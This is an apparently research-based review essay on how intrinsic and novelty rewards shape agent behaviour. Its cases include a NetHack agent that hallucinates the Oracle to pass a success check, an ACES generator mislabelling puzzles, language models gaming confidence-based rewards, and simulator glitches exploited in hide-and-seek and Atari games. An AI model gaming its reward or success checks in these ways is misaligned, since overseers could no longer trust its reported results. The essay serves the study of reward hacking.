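*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) describes a software package that researchers use to train *NetHack* agents. In the package's Oracle task, the agent's only reward is a large one for reaching the Oracle, who lives somewhere between levels five and nine. An agent usually has to find several staircases, search whole levels and survive many fights before it gets that reward.

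Klissarov and colleagues added Motif's reward, weighted at 0.1, to the task reward, weighted at 10. The resulting agents succeeded at a task on which no method had made progress without copying expert players. When the researchers watched the agents play, they saw them almost never go past the first level.

In *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, co-lead author Pierluca D'Oro describes what the agent did instead. It runs in circles for thousands of steps until a monster called a yellow mold appears. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes its character hallucinate and see monsters as other, randomly chosen creatures. The agent then stays beside a monster without attacking it until the monster happens to look like the Oracle. The software then marks the task complete, because it only checks whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent's on the screen.

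A reader of D'Oro's post doubted that this could work so often. *NetHack* has about 385 types of monster, so an agent would need about 137 turns beside a monster for a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle:

1 − (384/385)¹³⁷ ≈ 0.30.

A weak character would rarely survive that long next to a hostile monster. The paper's other lead author looked into it and replied that the agent had avoided the danger by pressing "Enter", which changes the monster's hallucinated appearance without using up a turn, so the monster can't attack. By the same formula, about 885 presses give a 90% chance.

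The reported success rate is about 30% in the first version of the paper and in D'Oro's post, both from 2023. Dharna and colleagues give 40% in their 2026 account, citing the version that Klissarov and colleagues published at a conference in 2024. Neither figure measures how often agents reached the real Oracle, since most of these successes were hallucinated.

D'Oro calls the behaviour wireheading, which means interfering with the signal that measures success instead of succeeding. The game worked as intended, because hallucinating characters are supposed to see the wrong monsters. The fault lay in the success check, which relied on what the character saw. The behaviour is a clear exploit but a poor example of disruption, because the agent changed its own perception and left the dungeon mostly unchanged.

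### What the other agents did

The paper includes an unusually useful set of comparisons for a case of this kind.

| Reward | Result on the Oracle task |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | Never found the Oracle |
| Motif's reward alone | Never found the Oracle |
| Task reward plus a standard novelty bonus | No meaningful progress |
| Task reward plus a bonus that values all messages equally | No meaningful progress |
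| Task reward plus Motif | About 30% success, through hallucination |
| The same, with a reworded prompt for Llama 2 | Went down and found the real Oracle |
| Task reward plus Motif, with no credit while hallucinating | Solved, but less often |

The standard novelty bonuses were random network distillation and two more recent methods, E3B and NovelD. Klissarov and colleagues tried each at several weights, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the failures.

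The bonus that valued all messages equally is the most informative comparison for the claim about novelty. It kept Motif's counter but removed Llama 2's preferences, so it rewarded messages that were new in the current episode. Agents with this bonus did not find the exploit, so novelty alone was not enough here, although it might be with much more training.

Later work supports part of this account. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, reran Motif with a newer Llama model and compared it with their own method, which collects the language model's judgements while the agent is learning. Both methods did well, while agents trained on the task reward alone again failed completely.

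But a much simpler reward did too. It compared the words in each message with the words in a description of the goal. A language model's judgement may therefore not be essential, as long as the agent has some signal of which messages matter. Zheng and colleagues knew about the loophole but kept the task as a hard test of exploration, so their success rates can include hallucinated Oracles.

Klissarov and D'Oro's next project, *MaestroMotif* (2024), asks agents to reach Delphi, the part of the dungeon where the Oracle lives. The stated reason is that a player must pass through Delphi to win but doesn't have to meet the Oracle. A location check should also be harder to fool, because hallucination changes how monsters look but doesn't move the character.

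### Misalignment by composition

Klissarov and colleagues call it "misalignment by composition" when two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own, but an agent trained on their sum does something its designers didn't want. They suspect this could also happen in chatbots, which developers often train on several rewards at once.

The name understates the flaw in the task reward. The agent trained on that reward alone behaved acceptably only because it learned nothing. The reward function already gave full credit for a hallucinated Oracle, but the agent was too incompetent to collect it. D'Oro acknowledges this, describing the behaviour under each separate reward as aligned, whether competent or incompetent. On his account, the language model's feedback gave the agent general skills, which gave it more ways to exploit the task reward.

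Two details fit this account. The trick requires an agent to survive for a long time, kill a particular monster and eat it, and Motif rewards messages connected with killing and eating. Agents also found the Oracle much more consistently when the largest version of Llama 2 judged the messages than when either smaller version did. With the default prompt, the agents were presumably hallucinating the Oracle, so a better judge led to more exploitation.

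The result with the reworded prompt is harder to explain. That prompt called for nearly the same judgement from Llama 2, but included instructions to comment on uncertainty and to pick the message most likely to show improvement toward the goal. The agent trained on those preferences learned to go down through the dungeon to the real Oracle, which takes at least as much skill as eating a mold on the first level. If skill and a loophole were enough to produce the exploit, this agent should have used the loophole too.

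A likely explanation is that the intrinsic reward also influences which solution an agent finds first. The task reward is so rare that the first few successes matter a great deal, because training reinforces whatever led to them. As an invented example, suppose a cautious agent that lingers on the first level hallucinates an Oracle once in 10,000 episodes and reaches the real one once in a million. About 99% of its early successes will teach it to hallucinate. Another agent, with a slightly stronger preference for stairs, hallucinates an Oracle once in 100,000 episodes and reaches the real one once in 10,000. About 91% of its early successes will teach it to go down. A small change in preferences could therefore lead to very different behaviour without much difference in skill.

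When the researchers changed the success check so that a hallucinating agent got no credit, agents with the default prompt could solve the task properly, though less often. So the hallucinating agents had an easier route available and were not simply incapable of learning the intended one.

Klissarov and colleagues have released Llama 2's answers to both prompts, so anyone could test this explanation more directly by training the two reward models and comparing their scores for messages about eating, fighting and stairs. If the scores for stairs barely differ, that would count against the explanation. Trying more prompts would also help, because with only one rewording we can't tell whether hallucination is the usual result or the exception. D'Oro takes this finding as a sign that engineers may find it very hard to predict whether a system like this will behave as intended.

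### What happened to the pets

The Motif experiments also include a count of a destructive behaviour with and without the intrinsic reward, which is rare in this literature. A *NetHack* character starts the game with a pet, such as a kitten or a little dog. Agents trained on the game score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points.

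Agents trained on Motif's reward alone killed the pet 33.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points between runs. They also scored higher in the game than the agents trained on the score. Here the intrinsic reward made agents less destructive than the ordinary task reward, which favoured killing.

This is due to Llama 2's preferences, though, and those depend on the prompt. By default, messages about hurting the pet got some of the lowest scores. When the researchers told Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat, a message about whether to attack the little dog was among those that rose most in the ranking. An intrinsic reward built this way can favour or discourage harm, depending on a sentence of instructions.

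### False labels in a puzzle archive

The Oracle check relied on how a monster looked. A system for writing programming puzzles had a similar weakness, because it relied on how a puzzle was described. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023), in *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, built this system, called ACES, to produce Python puzzles that are both difficult and varied. ("Autotelic" means that the system sets its own goals.)

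A language model writes each puzzle and tries to solve it 50 times. A puzzle that the model solves 5 times gets a difficulty score of 90 out of 100, and ACES discards any puzzle that the model never solves. The model then labels the puzzle with the skills needed to solve it, from a list of 20 that includes recursion and geometry. Each combination of skills has its own cell in an archive, and the measure of diversity is the number of cells that contain at least one puzzle.

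To fill more cells, ACES picks a target cell at random and finds the three closest cells that already contain puzzles. It shows the model one puzzle from each as an example and asks for new puzzles that belong in the target cell.

In early experiments, the model wrote a description along with each puzzle. It often produced a simple, generic puzzle and listed the requested skills in the description, even though solving the puzzle didn't require them. The labelling step then relied on that description. Dharna and colleagues report that this happened in a test that started with only three puzzles in the archive, and that most of the cells filled with mislabelled code.

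The errors spread because ACES reuses its own puzzles as examples. Suppose one cell contains 50 correctly labelled puzzles, another contains only one mislabelled puzzle, and each cell is among the three closest to 300 targets. If ACES picks evenly among the puzzles in a cell, each correctly labelled puzzle serves as an example for about 6 targets, while the mislabelled one serves for all 300. The model then imitates the mislabelled puzzle's misleading description in new puzzles, which are placed in other rare cells.

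Dharna and colleagues describe the generator as lying to the labeller. A simpler explanation is that a language model asked for a puzzle about certain skills tends to mention those skills when it describes the result. ACES also never trained the model, so no reward could have taught it to mislabel. Instead, the archive selected for rare labels by using puzzles that had them as examples more often. ACES is therefore a good example of a gamed diversity measure but weak evidence about what a model learns when rewarded for diversity.

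Pourcel and colleagues fixed the problem by generating the description in a separate step, with no mention of the target skills. In the retelling, the labeller reads only the code, but in the paper it also receives this separately written description. To check the labels, they labelled 60 puzzles by hand. About 71% of the model's labels were correct, and it found 75% of those it should have. So some of the roughly 700 cells that ACES filled by the end of a run probably contain puzzles that don't belong there.

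In a second, more reassuring check, the researchers measured how varied the puzzles were using numerical representations from two other models, which ACES had not used to choose its targets. By this measure too, ACES's puzzles were more varied than those from the methods it was compared with. The researchers also point out that a puzzle accepting any answer with a probability of 1 in 50 would look extremely difficult while testing nothing, though they never saw the model use this loophole.

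### Language models rewarded for confidence

Training a language model on an intrinsic reward does change the model, so it is more comparable to training the game-playing agents. The best-documented failures come from rewarding a model for being confident in its own output, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding it for surprise. Confidence rewards are appealing because developers can use them on questions whose answers nobody has checked.

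A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability p. One measure of its uncertainty is the entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

which is close to zero when a single token has nearly all the probability. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes a reward that averages this entropy over the whole response and reverses the sign, so that confident responses earn more.

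*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares five rewards of this general kind. (Unsupervised RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, done without correct answers.) It finds that training on them eventually collapses, however carefully the researchers tune the settings, and that the way it collapses depends on the reward's formula.

One of the rewards multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens earns 0.35 and one of 100 tokens earns 0.00003. Models trained on this reward became more confident and gave answers that were much too short.

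Models trained on rewards based on average entropy had the opposite problem. They padded their responses with repeated text. For example, a response of 20 tokens with an entropy of 1 each has an average of 1. Adding 80 tokens of predictable repetition with an entropy of 0.05 each lowers the average to 0.24, which raises the reward without improving the answer.

The other two rewards, self-certainty and majority vote, degraded more slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the training data. Self-certainty measures how far the model's probabilities are from being spread evenly over all tokens. With majority vote, the model answers a question several times and earns a reward for whichever answer is most common.

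If a model gives a particular wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 35% of the time, majority voting will usually reward the wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not it is correct. This can help when the most likely answer is usually right. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), notes that rewarding low entropy helps only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and tends to be more confident when it is correct.

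A model can also game a reward for honest confidence, even when the developers have the correct answers. Tan, Lin and Motani (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, study models that state how confident they are in each answer. They warn that a badly designed reward can favor deliberately wrong answers, because the model can report its confidence in them perfectly.

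For example, suppose a model earns 0.5 for a correct answer, plus 1 − (c − y)² for its stated confidence c, where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. On a question it can get right 30% of the time, an honest attempt with a stated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.94 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 1. On a question it can get right 80% of the time, an honest attempt earns 1.24 on average, so gaming the reward helps only on the harder questions. Raising the reward for a correct answer to 1 removes the incentive in this example. Tan and colleagues show that selective gaming can arise with practical datasets and give methods for constructing rewards that resist it.

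Other developers have limited the confidence reward instead. *Know When to Explore* (2025) describes an early certainty signal that was easy to game. The remedy was to rescale the signal to between 0 and 1 within each group of responses, so that extreme probabilities no longer earned extreme rewards.

The survey describes EVOL-RL, a method that combines majority voting with a novelty reward for responses that differ in meaning, to counteract the collapse that comes from rewarding confidence alone. This requires a way to measure differences in meaning, and a model in training might learn to game that measure too.

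## Simulator glitches found with and without a novelty reward

The puzzle archive in ACES works on the same principle as quality-diversity search, a family of methods that collect many different behaviours instead of perfecting one. In some well-known cases, programs using these methods have found unexpected ways through a simulator. But agents trained only on a task reward have also found many glitches, so a glitch alone is weak evidence that an agent was seeking novelty.

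### Archives of different behaviours

Novelty search is the simpler ancestor of these methods. It ignores the task and rewards a candidate for behaving unlike earlier ones. The designer first picks a few numbers b that sum up a whole run, such as where a robot ended up. The usual novelty score is the average distance from b to its k nearest neighbours among the behaviours seen so far:

novelty(b) = (1/k) Σ ‖b − bᵢ‖.

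Unlike most of the bonuses discussed so far, which score single observations, novelty search scores the overall result of a run, so the designer's choice of b largely determines what counts as new.

Quality-diversity search brings back the task score. MAP-Elites, a widely used version, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best-scoring candidate in each cell. Suppose the candidates are walking robots, the score is speed, and the cells depend on how much of the time each foot touches the ground. A search for speed alone would probably discard a robot that slides at 1 metre per second if another walks at 3 metres per second. MAP-Elites keeps the sliding robot until it finds a faster one in the same cell, and meanwhile makes new candidates by varying it.

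### A humanoid that moved on its hips

Simulated walking tasks usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and prevents long periods of thrashing on the floor from obscuring the good steps that came before. In work published in 2024, Batra and colleagues removed this limit to see which gaits their quality-diversity method, PPGA, would find.

The researchers told Dharna and colleagues that PPGA was exploring every possible share of time each foot could be on the ground. They had assumed zero was impossible because a walker has to put its feet down. The simulated humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself forward with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Both feet had close to zero contact with the ground.

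PPGA was searching for gaits at all values of foot contact, which explains much of this result. It found one at a value that the researchers had thought impossible. They report nothing that suggests a physics error, since a body can slide along on its hips. The gait was therefore arguably an exploit, but probably not a glitch.

According to Dharna and colleagues, MAP-Elites found a similarly surprising way for an earlier six-legged robot to move quickly, by flipping upside down and keeping its feet off the ground.

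The humanoid case lacks a baseline trained on speed alone with the height limit removed. The closest comparison is *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), which rewarded simulated humanoids mainly for forward speed. It kept a height limit, ending a trial when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground or, in another version, within 0.9 metres of the feet. The humanoids still tended to exploit whatever the task left unconstrained and learned odd gaits, which varied a lot from run to run. Strange gaits therefore don't require a novelty reward, though an archive may preserve a slow, strange gait that training on speed would drop.

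### The treasure room in *Montezuma's Revenge*

Go-Explore applies the archive idea to situations in a game instead of styles of movement. In *Go-Explore*, the first paper on the method, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call it an enhanced quality-diversity algorithm based on MAP-Elites. The algorithm shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8 grid of grey blocks, and screens with identical grids share a cell in the archive. From a stored cell, the search takes random actions for up to 100 steps and adds any new cells it reaches to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new path replaces the old one.

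Novelty affects which cell the search picks. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the chance of picking a cell is proportional to roughly

1 + 0.1/√(c + 0.001) + 0.3/√(s + 0.001),

where c is the number of times the search has picked the cell and s is the number of times it has seen it. A cell seen once and never picked has a weight of about 4.5. One seen 100 times and picked 25 times has a weight of 1.05, so the search is about four times as likely to start from the new cell.

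Each level of the game ends in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points appear until the game moves the player on. In a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse", a certain sequence of actions lets the player stay there indefinitely while gems keep appearing. Of 100 Go-Explore runs, 57 finished the first level. In 51 of those, the highest-scoring path used the bug.

The score probably did more than novelty to keep the search there. When a higher-scoring path replaces an old one, Go-Explore resets c to zero, so the cell counts as promising again. If the treasure room cell above had fallen to a weight of 1.05, another gem would raise it to about 4.2, even if the room looked the same.

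A second version of Go-Explore provides similar evidence. Ecoffet and colleagues defined its cells by the character's position, the room, the level and the keys held, and multiplied a cell's weight by 0.1 for each level it was behind the furthest one reached. This version found 238 rooms on average, compared with 35 for the first, but none of its highest-scoring paths used the bug. This isn't a clean test, because the definition of a cell and the preference for later levels changed together. Still, if a wider search for new situations led directly to more exploitation, we would expect the opposite result.

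An agent without Go-Explore's archive also found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) describes training an agent on the game's reward and recordings of expert play. In some test games, the resulting policies used a previously unreported bug, and the highest score was 804,900. The experts had done much of the exploring, since their recordings could lead the agent to places it would rarely have reached alone.

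By 2026, the treasure room bug was familiar enough that Mhammedi and Cohan screened for it by discarding any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. The policies they tested this way were trained only on the game's own reward, so the precaution was not a response to novelty-seeking.

The paper doesn't report whether its search also found the lost-key bug when run without its novelty term. This would be useful to know, because the bug occurs in the middle room of every level, including the first.

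### Hide-and-seek with only a task reward

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with boxes, ramps and walls. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 96 of the 240 steps, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward. Agents that strayed too far from the play area received a penalty of 10. The agents received no reward for novelty or for touching objects.

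After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and after another 10 million, the hiders began dragging the ramps away and locking them.

Box surfing appeared after 380 million episodes in total. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box, rode the box to the shelter and jumped in. This works because an agent's movement action applies a force to its own body whether or not it is on the ground, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can push both itself and the box. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

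Two other tricks helped the hiders. Dharna and colleagues report, partly from the team's blog post, that hiders pushed ramps into a corner at a precise angle that made the simulator let the ramps pass through the wall and out of play. In an early version with no outer boundary, hiders grabbed a wall and ran away backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The team then added outer walls and a penalty for leaving. When Baker and colleagues removed the outer walls in later tests, a milder form of the behaviour returned, with a lone hider running away behind a box.

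Pushing a ramp through a wall exploits a clear physics glitch. Box surfing exploits how the designers let agents move, and running away with a wall exploits only the missing boundary.

In a variant of the game, the seekers earned points by collecting food and the hiders lost the same number. While the seekers still couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a fort around the food. Trapping the seekers is about as direct a case of agents controlling their environment, and each other, as any in this literature. It involved no glitch, and a task reward was enough to produce it.

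### Exploration bonuses in the same playground

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in this playground on exploration bonuses instead of the hide-and-seek reward. Some agents earned a count-based bonus of 0.1/√N, and others earned a bonus from random network distillation. The researchers started agents and objects in one quarter of the area, leaving the rest to explore, and measured how far the agents and boxes moved in an episode.

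The outcome depended on how a state was defined. When the counter recorded only the positions of the boxes, a single agent learned to move around and consistently handled the boxes. When the counter also recorded the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything that one to three agents could observe, the agents moved less and the boxes moved much less. Distillation did slightly better than counting when both used the full observations.

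A rough calculation shows why. The counter sorts each measurement into 30 bins. If it records only one box's position on the floor, there are 30 × 30 = 900 possible states, and the agent can reach a new one only by moving the box. If it also records the agent's own position and heading, the agent can visit up to 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 states without moving the box. Walking around and turning then earn as much reward as pushing a box, and are easier to learn. Similarly, the tactile robots of Iten and colleagues handled objects much more when their reward was specific to touch.

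Baker and colleagues conclude that counting works in complex environments only if someone picks the interesting measurements by hand, while competition between teams led to box-handling without this help. That is a reasonable reading, but the comparison is limited because each version had only three runs, the bonus agents started from a smaller area than the hide-and-seek agents, and the researchers tracked box movement somewhat differently for the two groups.

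More importantly for the claim about disruption, the researchers measured movement, not glitches, so we don't know whether the bonus agents ever surfed on a box or pushed one through a wall. They may well have done so without anyone reporting it, since such glitches are memorable mainly when they help an agent win. The comparison does show that agents with broad novelty bonuses rarely handled objects in an environment where agents with a task reward built forts and barricades and found several exploits.

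### Other glitches that paid in points

The *StarCraft II* agents exploited a gap between the game and the software that researchers had wrapped around it. Each agent controlled one unit in a small battle, and the team did not use extra rewards to guide them. According to Jakob Foerster's account in Dharna and colleagues, when the agents ran out of the area where they had control, the game handed the units back to its built-in AI, which fought well and won rewards for the agents. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

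The Atari game *Q\*bert* has a bug that gives players free points. *Back to Basics* (2018) trained agents on the game with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a network's weights and builds on the versions that score best. One agent found a way to complete the first level without the game moving on to the second. The platforms started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues, who retell the story, describe the agent as moving seemingly aimlessly while it gained points. The method selected only for score, even though the movement might look like play or curiosity.

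The agent apparently didn't trigger the bug every time. After five hours of training, the best *Q\*bert* result was an average of 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. If an ordinary game scores about 15,000 and a game with the bug scores a million, using the bug in a quarter of games would give an average of about 261,000 and a standard deviation of about 427,000, very close to the reported figures. The method's other two results were about 16,700 and 5,100, which suggests those agents seldom or never used the bug.

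Lehman and colleagues also describe a program that evolved ways to brake landing aircraft. It reached nearly perfect scores suspiciously early by overflowing the simulator's calculation of the force on the braking cable.

Learned simulators can also have exploitable faults. In a case that Dharna and colleagues retell, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of the video game *Doom*. The agent found movements that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting and extinguished fireballs as they formed. These movements have no such effect in the real game, and Ha and Schmidhuber warn that such policies look good in the learned model but fail in the actual game.

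### Finding a glitch and continuing to use it

An agent can exploit a glitch only if it reaches the situation where the glitch can occur, and a novelty bonus can help it get there. Bellemare and colleagues report that by the time their agent with a count bonus had seen 15 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent without the bonus had seen only two. At that point, the agent without the bonus could not have found a bug in the treasure room at the end of the level, however large the reward for exploiting it.

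Once an agent has triggered a glitch, its incentive to use it again depends on whether doing so earns more reward. Suppose a glitch lies in a remote part of a game and is worth 1,000 points each time. An agent trained on score reaches that area in one of every 10,000 episodes, and an agent with a novelty bonus reaches it in one of every 100. For either agent, one visit in 1,000 triggers the glitch by accident. The bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has used the glitch.

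| Reward | Expected accidental discoveries in a million episodes | Payment for the first use | Payment for the hundredth use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 1,000 points | 1,000 points |
| Novelty | 10 | bonus of 1 | bonus of 0.1 |
| Score and novelty | 10 | 1,000 points and a bonus of 1 | 1,000 points and a bonus of 0.1 |

In this example, the agent trained on score would probably never find the glitch, and the agent trained on novelty would find it but gradually stop using it. The agent trained on both is the most likely to find it and keep using it. Go-Explore's first version and the *NetHack* agent that hallucinated its Oracle both resemble this third agent.

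The numbers in the table are invented, and the real advantage of a bonus could be much smaller. Measuring it would take experiments that count the glitches found under each reward. The numbers are also based on a glitch that looks the same every time. A glitch that kept producing unpredictable images, as the cycling colours in *Pong* may have done, could keep a surprise-seeking agent engaged even if it earned no points.

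Such a glitch would also be better evidence of a novelty drive. If agents with a novelty bonus kept triggering a fault that earned no score, and equally experienced agents without the bonus did not, the task reward could not explain the difference. No case in this section fits this description. The glitches involving the treasure room, the lost key and the *Q\*bert* platforms all earned points, and box surfing and the missing boundary in *StarCraft II* helped agents win. The hip-sliding humanoid comes closest, but its designers were explicitly searching for unusual patterns of foot contact.

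Other things besides novelty rewards can also lead agents into a wide range of situations. In hide-and-seek, each team's new tactics put the other team in situations it hadn't met before, which may be why box surfing appeared so late, after the hiders had learned to lock up the ramps. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, expert recordings also widened the range of situations the agent encountered.

A novelty bonus does not guarantee wide coverage either. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet and colleagues compared two agents on a task where a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a shelf. One was Go-Explore, and the other earned a count bonus for visiting the same kind of cells Go-Explore used. The bonus agent trained for a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore, but reached only a fraction of the cells and never learned to grasp the object reliably. Go-Explore chose its actions at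 random, so its advantage came from remembering promising situations and returning to them. That ability may matter more for finding glitches in remote parts of a simulator than having a policy that has learned to seek novelty.

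## Experiments that measured what intrinsic reward changes

A few studies have compared agents trained with and without an intrinsic reward. They found clear changes in behaviour, including some improvements, but they measured routes, collisions, map coverage and faults found, which are only loosely related to disruption.

### Why a bonus can change the best policy

Suppose an agent stands one step from an exit worth 1, with a discount factor of 0.99, and earns a bonus of 0.05/n for the nth step it spends on the same tile in an episode. Leaving at once is worth 1. If the agent first turns on the spot for one step, it earns 0.025 for its second step on the tile and the exit is then worth 0.99, for a total of 1.015. The next bonuses are 0.017, 0.0125 and 0.01, while each step of delay lowers the exit's value by about 0.01. Even this small, fading bonus therefore changes the best policy from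 leaving at once to turning on the spot for three steps first. A fourth step would gain the agent nothing.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues call this "procrastinating" in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). They studied it in DoorKey, a small grid puzzle where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also tested a way to prevent it that builds on an older result about extra rewards.

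### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their solution, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards the agent for moving from s to s′ by

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gets a reward for reaching a state with a higher potential and loses that reward when it leaves. Forbes and colleagues mention a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Suppose the reward were instead based on a potential of 1 when the robot touches the ball and 0 when it doesn't. With a discount factor of 0.99, a touch earns 0.99, and letting go one step later earns −1, which is discounted to −0.99. The two cancel, so vibrating earns no net reward.

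The same thing happens over a whole episode. When we add up the discounted extra rewards over N steps, all the potentials in between cancel and leave

γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state).

If the final potential is 0, the total is fixed before the agent acts, so it can't affect which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, apart from simple rescaling, any change to the reward without this form can make a worse policy look best, unless we know more about the environment.

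Novelty bonuses don't fit the original form because they depend on what the agent has already seen, not just on its current state. Forbes and colleagues give the agent the bonus as usual and subtract it later, adjusted for discounting. One version subtracts the total at the end of the episode. A more general method, generalized reward matching, can subtract each bonus after a fixed delay. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of ten steps, a bonus of 0.05 leads to a deduction of 0.05/0.99¹⁰, or about 0.055. Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the best policy as long as the bonus doesn't depend on the agent's future actions, a condition most empowerment rewards don't meet.

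The table shows how many steps trained DoorKey agents took per episode. The bonus was α/n for the nth visit to a position, and the corrected versions also subtracted the average bonus.

| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 35.9 | 634.8 (never learned) | 634.8 (never learned) |
| Task and bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Bonus taken back at the end | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
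| Bonus taken back after ten steps | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

With the largest bonus, a step onto a new tile added 0.025 to the reward, while a step of delay reduced the reward by at most 0.005, so detours were worthwhile. Agents with the uncorrected bonus took over 60% longer than those that lost each bonus after ten steps. But without any bonus, agents with these settings never learned the task. The figures appear to come from one training run per setting, with 16 copies of the puzzle in parallel, so the small differences may not mean much.

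The guarantee covers only the best policy, so an agent could still do damage while it is learning. Forbes and colleagues rely on the agent being slow to discover that the bonus is worthless in the long run, because the bonus encourages exploration until then. The guarantee also depends on having a task reward. An agent trained on curiosity alone would have its entire reward taken back, which would make all policies equally good. And if the task reward doesn't depend on whether a tower of blocks falls over, the corrected reward gives the agent no reason to leave the tower standing.

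The correction can also make learning harder. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried several methods of this kind in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and none did better than the ordinary distillation bonus. They then developed a method that adjusts a bonus only when, according to the agent's own value estimates, it would change which action the agent prefers. This method outperformed the ordinary bonus.

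### Comparing where agents go

Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, point out that most evaluations of intrinsic rewards measure only the score. Many also use games that an ordinary agent can't learn, so there is no normal behaviour to compare with. They instead chose five grid puzzles, four of which PPO could usually learn without a bonus. The five were a small and a large version of DoorKey, an empty room with a goal in the corner, four connected rooms, and a room where the agent had to open a red door and then a blue one.

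The experiments tested three intrinsic rewards: a count bonus of 1/√N, prediction-error curiosity with features trained to recover the agent's action, and maximum entropy. Maximum entropy rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random, so it isn't really a novelty reward. The experiments also included agents trained with each reward corrected by generalized reward matching. Each combination of reward and puzzle had ten runs.

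To compare behaviour, the researchers ran the trained agents for 5,000 steps on each of ten random maps and recorded the share of time they spent on each tile. The divergence between two agents is the sum of the differences in these shares,

D = Σ |p(tile) − q(tile)|,

where p is for the agent with the intrinsic reward and q is for the baseline. A value of 0 means that they divided their time identically, and 2 means that they never visited the same tile. If the baseline spends 60% of its time on one tile and 40% on another, and the other agent does the reverse, the divergence is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. So a divergence of 0.4 means that a fifth of the agent's time went to different places.

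| Reward | Small DoorKey | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Count bonus, corrected | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Maximum entropy, corrected | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Prediction error, corrected | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

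Some of these differences are improvements. In the empty room, the maximum-entropy agents almost always took the best route, while the baseline sometimes took a slower one. In the small DoorKey, the baseline failed in two of ten runs, while agents with a count bonus or curiosity succeeded in all ten. In the large DoorKey, only agents with a count bonus learned the task, in four of ten runs without the correction and six of ten with it.

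In the four-room puzzle, all three uncorrected rewards lowered the average score. Movement maps show that the maximum-entropy and curiosity agents spent a lot of time exploring inside rooms instead of looking for the goal. In the two-door puzzle, the maximum-entropy agents learned to open the red door but seemed to ignore the blue one.

The study doesn't compare baseline agents with each other. Agents with the same reward can settle on different routes because training involves chance. In the empty room, for example, many routes are nearly equally good. If two baseline agents typically had a divergence of 0.3, most of the count bonus's divergence of 0.42 could be due to chance.

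The correction brought agents closer to the baseline in only five of the twelve comparisons. This doesn't contradict the proof, since neither the baseline nor the corrected agents had necessarily reached the best policy. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues make this point, and suggest that the side effects of intrinsic rewards may be less undesirable than the literature implies. That seems fair for these small puzzles, although they contained almost nothing the agents could damage.

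### Training agents to misbehave

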